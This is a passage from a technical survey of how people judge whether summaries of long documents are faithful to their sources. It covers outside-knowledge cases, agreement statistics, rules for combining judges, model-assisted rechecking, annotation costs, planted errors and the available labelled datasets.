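Field knowledge can also make a judge too generous. Suppose the summary of the audit says, "Replacing the pipes reduced children's exposure to lead." An engineer may find this too obvious to question, but the auditors wrote nothing about exposure or children. The editor, who knows less about the field, is more likely to notice that the report doesn't say this.

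Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, give a real example from a short article about golf. According to the article, Jack Nicklaus became the youngest person to wear a green jacket in 1963, and by 1986 he had six. A model wrote that he had won the Masters Tournament six times. Golf followers know that the winner of the Masters receives a green jacket, so they see the statement as fully supported, but other readers don't.

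The researchers define a separate label, "Out-Dependent", for such sentences. Let D be the document, E the facts about the world outside it, and s the sentence in the summary. The symbol ⊨ means "entails" and ⊭ means "does not entail". A sentence is Out-Dependent if

D ⊭ s, but (E ∪ D) ⊨ s

A summary sentence may follow from the document and outside facts together but not from the document alone. Under a strict definition of consistency, a judge should accept a sentence only if it follows from the document alone. A specialist who forgets which facts came from the document is in effect checking the sentence against the document and outside facts together, and will accept more sentences.

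Ding and colleagues count knowledge of language, including the meanings of words, as part of the document. By this rule, a judge may use the fact that a service line is a kind of pipe, but not the fact that lead harms children. The boundary is not always clear. To a golf journalist, "wearing the green jacket" may just mean "winning the Masters", yet Ding and colleagues treat the connection as an outside fact.

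Such cases are common enough to affect results. On average across the models, about 9% of the 2,044 summary sentences were Out-Dependent. If judges can choose only "supported" or "unsupported", specialists could accept most of these sentences and general readers could reject them, with both groups believing they had followed the instructions. The sources were short, so the rate for long technical reports could be higher or lower.

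The two annotators were graduate students in language processing, not specialists in the subjects of the articles. They used web searches to fill gaps in their knowledge, and had to cite a reliable page whenever they chose "Out-Dependent". A web search is enough for an article on golf, but may not be for a paper on cystic fibrosis that the annotator can't follow. For technical documents, researchers could pair a specialist with a close reader. The specialist would explain terms and identify equivalent statements, and the close reader would ask for the passage that supports each one. If the specialist can justify a statement only from a textbook, the pair would label it as dependent on outside knowledge.

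## Agreement between judges and the errors they all miss

The simplest measure of agreement between judges is raw agreement, the share of units to which they gave the same label. Raw agreement can mislead when a summary contains few errors, because two judges who accepted every statement without reading the source would agree on every one. Most researchers therefore correct it for chance.

### Correcting for chance

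For two judges, a common correction is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the raw agreement, and pₑ is the agreement expected if each judge kept their own number of each label but assigned the labels at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at chance level, and negative for agreement below chance.

Suppose that two judges label 100 claims from summaries of audit reports:

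| | Judge B accepts | Judge B rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Judge A accepts | 90 | 4 |
| Judge A rejects | 4 | 2 |

The two judges agreed on 92 of 100 claims, and each accepted 94 and rejected 6. If they had judged at random at these rates, they would both have accepted a claim 88.4% of the time (0.94 × 0.94) and both rejected it 0.4% of the time (0.06 × 0.06), so the agreement expected by chance, pₑ, is 0.887. Kappa is therefore (0.92 − 0.887) / (1 − 0.887), or 0.29.

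The low kappa reflects a real weakness, even though the judges agree on 92 claims out of 100. Of the ten claims that at least one judge rejected, both rejected only two. If the judges had instead both accepted 46 claims, both rejected 46 and split on eight, raw agreement would still be 92%, but chance agreement would be only 50% and kappa would be 0.84.

Kappa can also fall simply because the summaries get better. If two judges each catch 80% of errors and wrongly reject 2% of supported claims, independently, their kappa is 0.63 when half of the claims are wrong but only 0.35 when 2% are wrong. A low kappa on summaries from a strong model therefore doesn't prove that the judges were careless.

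Fleiss's kappa applies the same idea to three or more judges, by averaging over every pair of judges and pooling their labels to estimate chance agreement. Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. In the example with 100 claims, alpha is also 0.29. Alpha has the advantage of handling missing labels and rating scales, where a 4 against a 5 is a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 5.

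The choice of agreement statistic matters when one label is much more common than the other. Krishna and colleagues reported both Fleiss's kappa and Randolph's kappa for their clause labels. With two labels, Randolph's kappa sets chance agreement at 50%, regardless of how often the judges chose each one.

| Source | All three judges agree | Randolph's kappa | Fleiss's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science-fiction stories | 82% | 0.76 | 0.74 |
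| Biomedical papers | 74% | 0.65 | 0.53 |

Agreement is lower for the papers than for the stories, by 0.21 on Fleiss's kappa and 0.11 on the other statistic. These figures imply that the more common label, presumably "supported", made up about three quarters of the labels for the papers but only about two thirds for the stories. About half of the gap in Fleiss's kappa therefore comes from this difference in the mix of labels, not from how often the judges agreed.

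### What researchers report

Each study in the table below had three judges label every unit.

| Study | Source | Unit | Statistic | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koh and colleagues | scientific papers and government reports | sentence | Fleiss's kappa | 0.52 |
| Krishna and colleagues | science-fiction stories | clause | Fleiss's kappa | 0.74 |
| Krishna and colleagues | biomedical papers | clause | Fleiss's kappa | 0.53 |
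| Bishop and colleagues | biomedical papers | sentence | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.76 |
| Bishop and colleagues | other scientific papers | sentence | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.54 |
| Subbiah and colleagues | short stories | sentence | Fleiss's kappa | 0.85 |

Higher agreement doesn't mean a better study. Bishop and colleagues showed their judges only short excerpts, and Subbiah and colleagues used stories that a judge can read in a few minutes. Averaging also raises agreement. When Bishop and colleagues averaged each judge's labels for three sentences into one score for the summary, alpha for the non-biomedical papers rose from 0.54 to 0.70.

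The judges in the study by Koh and colleagues may also have had a harder task than the others, because the figures probably measure agreement on which of the seven types of error a sentence contained, not just whether it contained one. On average, 84% of the judges chose the majority's label for a sentence. With three judges and only two possible labels, their kappa of 0.52 would require at least 88%. Pagnoni and colleagues had used the same types on short news articles and reported a kappa of 0.58 and 91% agreement with the majority.

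The two researchers who labelled errors for *LongNovel* had even higher agreement scores, from 0.820 for errors about time to 1.000 for four other types, including false causes and invented events. But these scores are for individual types of error, so they are not comparable with a score for all units together, and the score for a type with few examples can easily reach 1.

### Judges who agree on a wrong answer

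Kappa and alpha measure whether judges give the same labels, not whether the labels are right. Suppose 10 out of 100 claims lack support, and two judges reject the same five of these and accept the other 95 claims. Their kappa is 1, but they have missed half the errors.

FaithBench is a 2025 dataset of labelled summaries of short texts. Ding and colleagues found that all the annotators accepted a date in one summary that a reader needs outside knowledge to work out. The source described the Booker Prize shortlist in the prize's 46th year, and the summary dated it to 2014.

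To find out how many errors a standard protocol misses, Subbiah and colleagues had three groups judge the same 96 summaries of short stories:

- Three freelancers labelled every sentence. The researchers counted a summary as inconsistent if at least two freelancers rejected the same sentence.
- Three of the researchers judged each summary as a whole, without seeing any other labels, and discussed their disagreements until they settled on an answer.
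- Three new freelancers read possible errors that GPT-4 had proposed, wrote whether they agreed with each one, and then judged the whole summary. The researchers had instructed GPT-4 to propose something for every summary, and to argue both for and against it.

Before their discussion, all three researchers agreed on only 46% of the summaries. Three people tossing coins would agree on 25%.

The researchers then merged the results, accepting every error that they or the sentence-by-sentence judges had found and checking the errors from the GPT-4 group by hand. This left 60 summaries with at least one error. The table counts summaries, and some of its entries are calculated from the published percentages.

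| Protocol | Fleiss's kappa | Rejected | Confirmed | Missed, out of 60 | Found by this group alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence labels | 0.85 | 35 | 35 | 25 | 2 |
| Researchers' discussion | 0.27 | 43 | 43 | 17 | 4 |
| Suggestions from GPT-4 | 0.23 | 65 | 50 | 10 | 6 |

The group with the highest agreement, a kappa of 0.85, missed the most errors. Based on the sentence labels alone, 63.5% of the summaries were consistent, but after the merger only 37.5% were. The kappa alone would have given no reason to suspect this.

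The three kappas are not directly comparable, because the freelancers judged sentences while the other two groups judged whole summaries, which can invite averaging bias. The freelancers' kappa of 0.85 is also surprisingly high. In 21 of the 35 summaries that the first group rejected, the freelancers unanimously rejected no sentence. To reach 0.85 despite those splits, they must have unanimously rejected more than 30 sentences in the other 14 summaries, or over two per summary.

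All three groups tended to find errors about the main events of a story. The errors that only some groups found more often involved small details or slight shifts in meaning. Only the sentence-by-sentence judges noticed that a summary used mixed pronouns for a male narrator, and only the GPT-4 group noticed that a summary had merged two characters. In that story, a man turns down the main character's advances and his husband calls her "Karen", but in the summary one man does both.

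Suggestions from GPT-4 also misled people. The group that saw these suggestions rejected 65 summaries, but 15 of them (almost one in four) turned out to be consistent. The table shows no false alarms for the other two groups, but only because the researchers accepted every error those groups reported.

The overlap between groups can be used to estimate roughly how many faulty summaries all of them missed. Ecologists estimate animal populations the same way, by catching two samples and counting how many animals appear in both. The sentence-by-sentence judges rejected 35 summaries, the researchers rejected 43, and both groups rejected 24 of the same ones. If the groups worked independently and every faulty summary was equally easy to spot, the total number of faulty summaries would be 35 × 43 / 24, or about 63. The true number is probably higher, because errors that are hard for one group to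 spot tend to be hard for the other.

Subbiah and colleagues recommend combining several protocols and groups of judges. They advise using sentence or claim labels when false alarms would do the most harm. When missed errors would do more harm, they advise adding model suggestions, as long as someone checks the results. They also found it easier to merge labels when judges had located and explained each error.

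Each group was made up of different people, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the protocol from the effect of using new judges. Three new freelancers labelling sentences under the original rules might also have found errors that the first three missed. To test this, researchers would have to repeat one protocol with new judges and compare the gain with that from changing the protocol.

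The stories are short, so the missed errors provide little direct evidence about long documents. But these judges could easily read the whole story and still overlooked errors, mostly because they misread a detail or missed a twist. A judge of a 90-page report can make the same mistakes and can also miss a passage altogether, so judges of long documents probably miss errors too. The rate could still be quite different, since an audit report has fewer double meanings than a horror story.

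### Majority vote or any judge

When three judges disagree about a claim, researchers often take the majority's label. Alternatively, they can reject a claim if any judge rejects it. If each judge independently spots an error with probability p, the chances of recording the error are:

majority of three: 3p²(1 − p) + p³

any of three: 1 − (1 − p)³

If p is 0.5, a majority catches 50% of errors, no more than a single judge would, while the any-judge rule catches 87.5%. Both formulas also apply to false alarms, with p as the chance that a judge wrongly rejects a supported claim. Suppose that this chance is 5%, and that 10 out of 100 claims lack support:

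| Rule | Errors caught, out of 10 | Supported claims rejected, out of 90 |
|---|---|---|
| One judge | 5.0 | 4.5 |
| Majority of three | 5.0 | 0.7 |
| Any of three | 8.8 | 12.8 |

A majority vote removes nearly all the false alarms but doesn't find any more errors. Rejecting a claim whenever any judge rejects it finds most of the errors, but well over half of the rejected claims are supported. Untrained crowd workers, like those who marked hotel advertisements for Schmidtová and colleagues, can make this much worse.

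A majority vote is worse than a single judge at catching subtle errors, so majority labels favour obvious ones. If each of three judges has a 20% chance of noticing an error, it is recorded only 10% of the time when a majority must mark it, and 49% of the time when any one judge is enough.

In practice, judges' mistakes are not independent. If all three judges rely on the same keyword search, they tend to miss the same errors, and the any-judge rule gains much less than the formula predicts. Judges with different backgrounds or instructions are more likely to make different mistakes, which may be why merging the three groups of labels helped Subbiah and colleagues so much.

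Well-known datasets follow different rules for combining judges' labels. Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* how an earlier benchmark, TRUE, converted the labels of two sets of news summaries into a common format. In SummEval, a summary counts as consistent only if all three experts gave it the top score, so one doubtful expert is enough to reject it. In QAGS-C, at least two of the three judges must accept each sentence. It therefore takes less evidence to label a summary inconsistent in SummEval than in QAGS-C.

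Researchers can combine the two rules by using the any-judge rule to flag claims and then having someone recheck them. In the example with 100 claims, this person would recheck about 22 and could clear most of the 13 false alarms, but the errors that no judge noticed would remain.

### Second looks with help from models

A language model can also suggest possible errors for people to check in a second review. In *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs*, Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) did this with DeFacto, an existing dataset of human explanations of errors in summaries of short texts. A model listed as many candidate errors as it could, and the researchers decided which were real. The number of recorded errors rose by 31%, from 1,627 to 2,131.

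Of 500 summaries that the DeFacto judges had labelled consistent, 128 contained errors. The researchers removed another 88 because they couldn't decide whether the model's suggestions were right, and confirmed the remaining 284 as consistent. To check their own reliability, they had two people label 150 of the examples, and the two agreed with a kappa of 0.73.

Atasoy and colleagues reviewed labels in SummEval and QAGS-C, whose news articles average under 400 words. GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash checked every summary, gave a reason and quoted the words they marked as unsupported. At least one model's label differed from the original in 41 cases from QAGS-C and 242 from SummEval. Two of the researchers reviewed all 41 QAGS-C cases and the first 100 from SummEval.

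When both models disagreed with the original label, the reviewers sided with the models 71% of the time on QAGS-C and 87% of the time on SummEval. The published breakdown shows that this depended on what the models had concluded:

| Both models' verdict | QAGS-C: reviewers sided with the models | SummEval: reviewers sided with the models |
|---|---|---|
| The summary contains an error | 9 of 10 | 34 of 34 |
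| The summary is consistent | 6 of 11 | 21 of 29 |

The reviewers accepted 43 of the 44 errors that the models flagged, but only 27 of the 40 summaries that the models cleared. The original judges may have missed errors more often than they invented them, which would fit what Subbiah and colleagues found. But the reviewers could see the models' reasons and quotations, and a specific accusation is easy to believe. In the wildlife experiment, people accepted most wrong answers when they saw only a model's explanation.

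The procedure favoured the models in other ways. If the reviewers still disagreed after discussion, the final label came from a majority vote that counted the two reviewers, the two models and the original label. When both models disagreed with the original label, one reviewer's vote was enough to overturn it by three to two. The reviewers disagreed at first on 5 cases from QAGS-C and 17 from SummEval, so the vote could have settled at most 22 of the 141 cases. Each reviewer also applied their own definition of an unsupported statement.

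Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, avoided some of these problems. They used four models to recheck 160 single-sentence news summaries, and the models' combined label differed from the original in 39.4% of cases. Two of the researchers then relabelled the disputed summaries separately, in random order, without seeing either label. They concluded that 16.9% of the 160 original labels were wrong, which means they agreed with the models' label in about 43% of the disputed cases.

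That is much lower than the rates Atasoy and colleagues report, but the lack of visible explanations may not be the only reason. The models were also older. The original judges had rejected almost 90% of these summaries, so most of the disputes must have been about summaries that the judges rejected and the models accepted. Reviewers in the other study also sided with the models less often in disputes of this kind. A fair test would give all reviewers the same disputes and show the models' reasons to a random subset of the reviewers.

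Both teams left a label alone when the models agreed with it, so errors that the judges and the models had all missed stayed in the data. When Peisakhovsky and colleagues analysed the errors that four models had missed, the most common kind was a true fact that the source didn't contain. For example, one summary correctly named the asteroid on which a Japanese spacecraft had landed, but the name wasn't in the source. When annotators replaced such facts with plausible false ones, GPT-4o caught 88.1% of the false ones. Human judges who know the subject can also overlook true facts that aren't in the source. Models may therefore be least useful for catching the errors that experts miss most often.

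### Is disagreement noise or ambiguity?

A majority vote makes sense if a claim has one correct label and disagreement comes from mistakes. Some researchers argue that many claims can reasonably receive either label, so forcing a single answer discards information. Schmidtová and colleagues treated disagreement as useful information. They had 30 people judge each hotel advertisement and kept the percentage who found an unsupported statement. But so many of these workers marked correct passages that the percentage must also reflect a good deal of carelessness.

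Koupaee, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?*, tried to measure ambiguity directly. They call a summary ambiguous if it has several plausible readings and the source supports only some of them. For example, a news summary reported that Angela Merkel had spoken "after US President Donald Trump's comments on climate change and Brexit". The article supports this if it means that she spoke after Trump's comments on climate change and after Brexit, but not if it means that Trump commented on both subjects.

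Professional linguists checked 770 sentences from meeting summaries, and two experts made the final decisions. They marked 131 sentences, or 17%, as ambiguous. When Koupaee and colleagues removed these sentences, automatic metrics matched the human labels more closely in every setup tested.

Ding and colleagues found far less ambiguity in the wording of summaries, labelling fewer than 1% of sentences as ambiguous and about 9% as dependent on outside knowledge. The difference is partly due to Koupaee and colleagues' broader definition of ambiguity, which includes sentences that require an unstated inference. In one of their examples, the source says that a boy's parents rescued him from a pit, and the summary says that they "jumped in". Under a strict definition this sentence isn't ambiguous, since the source doesn't say how they reached him. A clearer rule would settle such cases, but not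 the sentence about Merkel.

Discussion helps to separate mistakes from ambiguity. The two researchers who relabelled disputed cases for Nahum and colleagues first agreed on 75.7% of them (kappa 0.49), and after discussing them agreed on 93.2% (kappa 0.85). More than two thirds of their disagreements disappeared, which suggests that most were oversights or misunderstandings, though some may have ended because one person was more persuasive. Agreement after discussion is also not evidence that the judges were reliable, because the discussion was meant to make them agree.

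Subbiah and colleagues resolved all of their disagreements this way, but they had already removed stories that were too ambiguous for them to agree on. Peisakhovsky and colleagues dropped 181 summaries (11%) that they could not decide about. Removing hard cases makes the dataset cleaner and raises agreement, but readers can no longer tell from the dataset how often such cases occur.

When two judges disagree about a long document, the claim may look ambiguous only because one of them missed some of the evidence. In the water audit, a judge who stops at the promise of new pipes on page 30 accepts a claim that a judge who reaches the loss of funding on page 84 rejects, though both understand it in the same way. If the judges quote the passages they relied on, a reviewer can see at once that one of them missed evidence.

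## What annotation costs in time and money

Extra judges, smaller units and second reviews can make labels more reliable, but each adds hours of work. A simple formula gives the approximate cost of a project:

cost = S × J × (R + n × t) × w + F

Here S is the number of summaries, J the number of judges per summary, R the time a judge spends reading the source, n the number of units in a summary, t the time per unit and w the hourly rate. F is the cost of screening applicants, training judges and adjudicating disputed labels.

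Suppose that three judges check summaries of ten different audit reports. Each judge earns $20 an hour and needs two hours to read a report, plus two minutes to check each of the 20 claims in its summary. Their pay for this work comes to about $1,600, three quarters of it for reading. If all ten summaries were of the same report, each judge would read it only once and the total would fall to $520, but the results might then reflect the peculiarities of that one report.

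Annotators spend much of their time on each unit searching the source for evidence. Ding and colleagues found this search to be the slowest part of labelling, even though their sources were short.

### What researchers have paid

Krishna and colleagues paid freelancers $15 to $20 an hour for the time they took, which sometimes exceeded the researchers' estimate by half an hour to an hour. They also paid all nine applicants for the screening task, although they hired only six. Judges who worked without highlights took a median of 41.4 seconds per unit, so at $16 an hour a label cost about 18 cents. For the first five units of a summary, the median was 115.6 seconds, or 51 cents. These medians may understate the cost. A judge who reads the whole story before labelling the first unit takes a very long time on that unit and a short time on the rest, and the one long time barely affects the median.

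Kim and colleagues paid a fixed $200 per book. Each book took about 11 hours on average, or $18 an hour, with a standard deviation of 6.34 hours. A reader who took one standard deviation longer than average earned less than $12 an hour, while one who took one standard deviation less earned about $43. A fixed fee therefore gives annotators a reason to work quickly rather than check carefully.

Kim and colleagues paid $5,200 for labels on 130 summaries and 3,158 claims, which is $40 per summary or $1.65 per claim. A claim cost nine times as much as one of Krishna and colleagues' units because it took longer, about 5.4 minutes on average. Readers also had to explain their labels, find quotations and comment on each summary.

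Each error costs more to find as models improve, because researchers have to pay for more labels to find it. At $1.65 per claim, finding an unfaithful claim cost about $14 in summaries by Mixtral, where 11.5% of claims were unfaithful, and about $79 in summaries by Claude 3 Opus, where 2.1% were.

Judging costs much less if nobody has to read the source. In *GAVEL*, Dou, Mamut and Xu (2026) paid four undergraduates $18 an hour for the related task of listing what summaries of legal cases include. The students worked from a checklist of 26 items, such as the filing date and settlement terms, and corrected lists that GPT-5 had already extracted. The summaries averaged 1,130 words and took about an hour each. Including some smaller tasks, the project took 160 hours and cost about $3,000.

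The students read only the summaries, so their work doesn't show whether the case files support what the summaries say. Dou and colleagues tested models on files of about 32,000 to 512,000 tokens. Someone reading 250 words a minute would need about 25 hours to read the longest.

Hourly rates also vary with the judges' qualifications. The table includes two projects on other kinds of summaries. For *Reranking-based Generation for Unbiased Perspective Summarization* (2025), judges spent about 15 minutes on each page. *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (2025) reports bonuses for good performance on top of the hourly rate.

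| Study | Judges | Pay per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Krishna and colleagues | freelancers | $15 to $20 |
| Kim and colleagues | people who had read the book | about $18 |
| Dou and colleagues | undergraduates | $18 |
| *Reranking-based Generation for Unbiased Perspective Summarization* | annotators | $22.50 |
| *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* | expert examiners | over $30 |
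| Cecil and Freedman | medical students and professionals, first round | over $18 |
| Cecil and Freedman | fact-checkers, final decision | $30 |
| Cecil and Freedman | general practitioners, final decision | $130 |

The practitioners earned more than four times as much per hour as the fact-checkers, but they answered from memory, while the fact-checkers had to search for evidence. Without the hours each group worked, it isn't possible to tell which was cheaper per decision.

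Final decisions can take up a large part of the budget. The chatbot answers in Cecil and Freedman's study had about 2,160 sections that contained a claim, and 834 of them went to the practitioners and fact-checkers. If a practitioner needed three minutes per section, one pass over the 834 sections would cost about $5,400, more than Kim and colleagues paid for all their labels.

### Costs that the totals leave out

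The $5,200 that Kim and colleagues spent equals 26 payments of $200. It doesn't cover electronic copies of the books, model fees or the time readers had already spent reading the books. The average book in the dataset has roughly 90,000 words and takes six hours to read at 250 words a minute. Paying for this reading at the same hourly rate as the annotation would have added about $2,800 to the total.

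Researchers who can't find judges familiar with the source have to pay people to read it or collect fewer labels. *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization* (2025) used human checks on summaries of only one book, because hiring several people to read and understand books or legal documents would have cost too much. In the survey by Krishna and colleagues, 20 papers described evaluating long summaries as expensive, difficult or time-consuming.

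Other projects appear to have cost nothing because their annotators were unpaid. Bishop et al. had unpaid colleagues label LongSciVerify. Three of them labelled 135 sentences from biomedical papers, giving 405 labels. If each label took one minute, general practitioners at $130 an hour would have charged about $880. The cost is modest even at that rate because judges read only two short excerpts per sentence.

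*Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026) shows how to price such work. Twelve academics, from master's students to professors, annotated research papers alongside their normal duties. The researchers valued this time at about €6,300, using the German Research Foundation's standard personnel rates. The time appears to total 160 hours, or about €39 an hour. Dou and colleagues' undergraduates earned about $3,000 for the same number of hours.

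### The same books at expert rates

The next table shows what the labels for the 26 books would have cost under other arrangements. It is only an illustration, since checking a summary of a novel doesn't require a doctor, but a project on hospital records or technical reports of similar length could need judges paid at such rates.

| Arrangement | Hours | Cost | Cost per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
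| One reader per book, as Kim and colleagues paid | 286 | $5,200 | $1.65 |
| One judge at $130 an hour | 286 | $37,180 | $12 |
| Three judges at $130 an hour | 858 | $111,540 | $35 |
| Three judges at $130 an hour, including six hours of reading per book | 1,326 | $172,380 | $55 |

Three readers at the original fee would have cost $15,600, so the expert rate accounts for more of the increase than the additional readers do.

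### Labelling only part of each summary

Krishna and colleagues tested whether judges could label only some of the units in a summary. They simulated this by drawing random subsets of their existing labels, from 10% to 90% of each summary's units, and comparing the resulting scores with the full ones. They used a different subset for each judge because early trials had shown that this was more accurate than using the same units for all judges.

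When scores were based on half of the units, their Kendall's tau with the full scores was 0.78 to 0.89. If no scores are tied, this means about 89% to 95% of pairs of summaries stayed in the same order. This correlation is somewhat inflated because the full scores include the labels in the subset. The standard deviation of the judges' scores was also 30% to 40% higher than with all the units. On the biomedical papers, scores based on 30% of the units or fewer varied more than ratings of whole summaries.

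Labelling half the units saves less than half the money, because judges still have to read the source and the first few units take the longest. If the first five units take 116 seconds each and later ones 40 seconds, labelling 10 of a summary's 20 units instead of all 20 cuts the labelling time by only a third. In the example with ten audit reports, where reading takes three quarters of the time, halving the labelling time would lower the cost by an eighth. The saving is greatest when judges already know the source.

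Partial labelling works well for comparing systems, because chance differences average out over many summaries. Suppose 90% of one system's units and 80% of another's are supported, and judges check 50 summaries from each system, with 20 units per summary. If units are independent, the standard error of the difference is 1.6 percentage points when judges label every unit and 2.2 when they label half, so the 10-point gap is clear in both cases.

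Labeling only part of a summary is a poor way to find rare errors. A judge who labels half of a summary has a 50% chance of missing its only unsupported unit. If three judges label different random halves, at least one of them sees that unit 87.5% of the time, but two or more see it only 50% of the time, so a majority often cannot confirm the error. Krishna and colleagues acknowledged this limit but thought it mattered little for the systems of 2023, which made many errors. The limit matters more for newer models because they make fewer errors.

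### Planting errors in correct summaries

Researchers can avoid much of the labelling by altering correct summaries, as Krishna and colleagues did for their screening task, and recording the new versions as faulty. Nobody has to search the source for the error, although someone should check that the change made the statement false. For example, swapping the names of two characters who both attended a party may leave the statement true.

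*LongNovel* combined planted errors with errors that models made on their own. It split 29 Chinese novels into sections of 2,000 to 6,000 tokens. For each section, one annotator drafted a summary and two others revised it. For English, it used books whose chapters already had human-written summaries. It then joined neighbouring sections into sources of about 16,000, 32,000, 64,000 or 100,000 tokens, and used Gemini 3 Pro to condense the joined summaries to between 900 and 1,500 words.

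To plant errors, the researchers had three models rewrite human-written summaries using eight prompts, one for each type of error: wrong entities, wrong numbers, wrong relationships, reversed statements, altered events, events in the wrong order, false causes and invented events. To collect natural errors, they had three models summarise the sources. Two more models scored these summaries for consistency and gave reasons, and another model gave the final score, from 0 to 5. Summaries that score 0 to 2 count as faulty and those that score 3 to 5 count as consistent, although one that scores 3 could still contain an error.

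| Origin of the summary | Number in the test set |
|---|---|
| Human-written summaries, joined and condensed | 212 |
| Human-written summaries with planted errors | 156 |
| Summaries written and labelled by models | 232 |

Half of the 600 test summaries count as faulty, and planted errors account for just over half of those. Two researchers checked 204 of the 600 summaries by comparing a faulty version with a sound one and with the source. They reached an agreement of 0.902 on whether a summary contained errors.

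Comparing two versions of a summary is quicker than judging one on its own, because the differences show where an error might be. It is also easier, because the judges know that one version is supposed to contain an error. Their high agreement therefore doesn't show that they would have found the same errors without a second version to compare. The labels of the other 396 summaries depend on how the researchers made those summaries or on the models' outputs.

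Researchers choose how often each type of planted error occurs, so the mix can differ from that of natural errors. In *LongNovel*, the eight types are roughly balanced, whereas Kim and colleagues' readers mostly found errors about events and about characters' situations or relationships. Planted errors also don't come from misreading the source, because a model makes them by altering a correct summary. A prompt that asks for a wrong name is unlikely to produce a misreading like the terrier "named Tomorrow".

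Most altered statements are easier to catch than natural errors because they conflict with a particular passage. The prompts used to generate false causes and invented events produce some harder cases, but only of the kinds the researchers thought of.

Rewritten text may contain clues that have nothing to do with the source. Adding the human-written and altered summaries to a training set of natural ones raised a small model's balanced accuracy on the shortest sources from 0.577 to 0.773. The test set also contains planted errors, so part of the gain may come from the small model learning how the rewriting models phrase false statements. The larger training set may also have helped.

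### Having models label and people check

A model can also label natural errors, so that people only have to check a sample. Rykov, Petrushina and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Lie, We Learn*, used this method for PsiloQA, a dataset of about 70,000 short answers to questions in 14 languages. These aren't summaries, but the dataset shows how low the price can be. GPT-4o wrote questions and correct answers from Wikipedia passages, and 24 models answered the questions without seeing the passages. GPT-4o then compared each answer with the passage and the correct answer, and marked the words that were wrong.

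The labelling cost an estimated $535. For comparison, Rykov and colleagues estimated that human labels for the 5,934 answers in the question-answering part of RAGTruth, an earlier dataset, cost roughly $3,000. Two annotators labelled each answer for $25 an hour.

The figures Rykov and colleagues report don't match their claim that their dataset is more than 17 times cheaper. The total costs differ by a factor of 5.6, and the costs per answer differ by a factor of about 66, with less than one cent for a model's labels and 51 cents for people's. The $535 also excludes the cost of writing the questions, generating the answers and having people check the labels.

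Three people with master's degrees checked 100 of the English answers. Rykov and colleagues measured overlap by dividing the number of characters both sides marked by the number either side marked. Overlap averaged 76.8% between two people and 71.0% between GPT-4o and the people's combined marks. GPT-4o therefore came close to human performance on this sample, but the check did not cover the other 13 languages.

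GPT-4o had a short passage and a correct answer to compare with, which is far easier than checking a claim against a novel. Long sources also cost more to check. When Kim and colleagues tested models as checkers, they gave some of them the entire book for every claim, and the cost limited the test to seven books. At Rykov and colleagues' price of $4 per million input tokens, reading an average book once for each of the 3,158 claims would cost about $1,500. Checking all the claims about a book in one request would cut this to about $13 for the 26 books, but the model would have to check about 120 claims at once.

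People who correct a model's work may also favour that model. Dou and colleagues' students corrected GPT-5's lists, and the researchers then used the corrected lists to compare five models. GPT-5 came first with 72.2 points out of 100, and the next model had 69.2. The students may have kept some GPT-5 choices that they would not have made themselves, which could explain such a small lead.

Another option is to reserve the expensive judges for disputes, as Cecil and Freedman did. GPT-5 alone flagged an error in 389 of the 834 sections they sent to practitioners for a final decision. It found 71% of the errors that the practitioners confirmed, while first-round reviewers individually found 21%. This comparison favours GPT-5, because its flags helped determine which sections the practitioners saw. But new runs of GPT-5, which had no such influence, still found a median of 67%, and Gemini 3.5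 Flash found 59%.

Errors that both the first-round reviewers and the model missed mostly remain uncounted, as with the rechecked news summaries. Checking a random sample of the undisputed labels would show roughly how many are wrong. For n labels, the margin of error at 95% confidence is at most 0.98/√n, or about 10 percentage points for 100 labels and 5 for 400. At Kim and colleagues' pace, checking 400 claims would take about 36 hours and cost $660 if the judges had already read the books.

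## The public datasets and why there are so few

Researchers who need human labels for summaries of long documents can pay for new ones or download an existing dataset. Koh and colleagues published an early, unnamed dataset, and Krishna and colleagues followed with *LONGEVAL*. Other datasets include LongSciVerify (Bishop and colleagues), DiverSumm (Zhang, Xu and Perez-Beltrachini), *UniSumEval* (Lee and colleagues) and *FABLES* (Kim and colleagues). For *Evaluating the Factuality of Zero-Shot Summarizers across Varied Domains* (2024), Ramprasad and colleagues had specialists label summaries of US bills and biomedical papers. In *Discourse-Driven Evaluation* (2025), Zhong and Litman built LegalSumm from Canadian court opinions. In *LCFO* (2024), Costa-jussà, Andrews and colleagues collected ratings of summaries from seven fields.

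| Dataset | Sources | Average source | Summaries | Unit | Judges per unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koh and colleagues | scientific papers, government reports | over 6,000 tokens | 408 | sentence | 3 |
| *LONGEVAL* | science-fiction stories, biomedical papers | 5,194 and 3,092 words | 120 | clause | 3 |
| LongSciVerify | biomedical and other scientific papers | 3,777 and 6,236 words | 90 | sentence, three per summary | 3 |
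| DiverSumm | reports, papers, news, meetings | 669 to 4,612 words | 563 | varies, converted to one label per summary | 3 in the two largest parts |
| Ramprasad and colleagues | US bills, biomedical papers | 1,681 and 1,797 words | 200 | sentence | 2 |
| *UniSumEval*, long part | reports, papers, stories, interviews, meetings | 978 to 6,296 words | 980 | sentence | 2 or more |
| LegalSumm | Canadian court opinions | 2,874 words | 50 | whole summary | 2 |
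| *FABLES* | recent books, mostly novels | 121,467 tokens | 130 | claim | 1 for most books |
| *LCFO* | documents from seven fields | 4,814 words | about 3,000 | whole summary | 3 |

The lengths for *LONGEVAL* are averages for the collections from which its sources come.

### What each dataset contains

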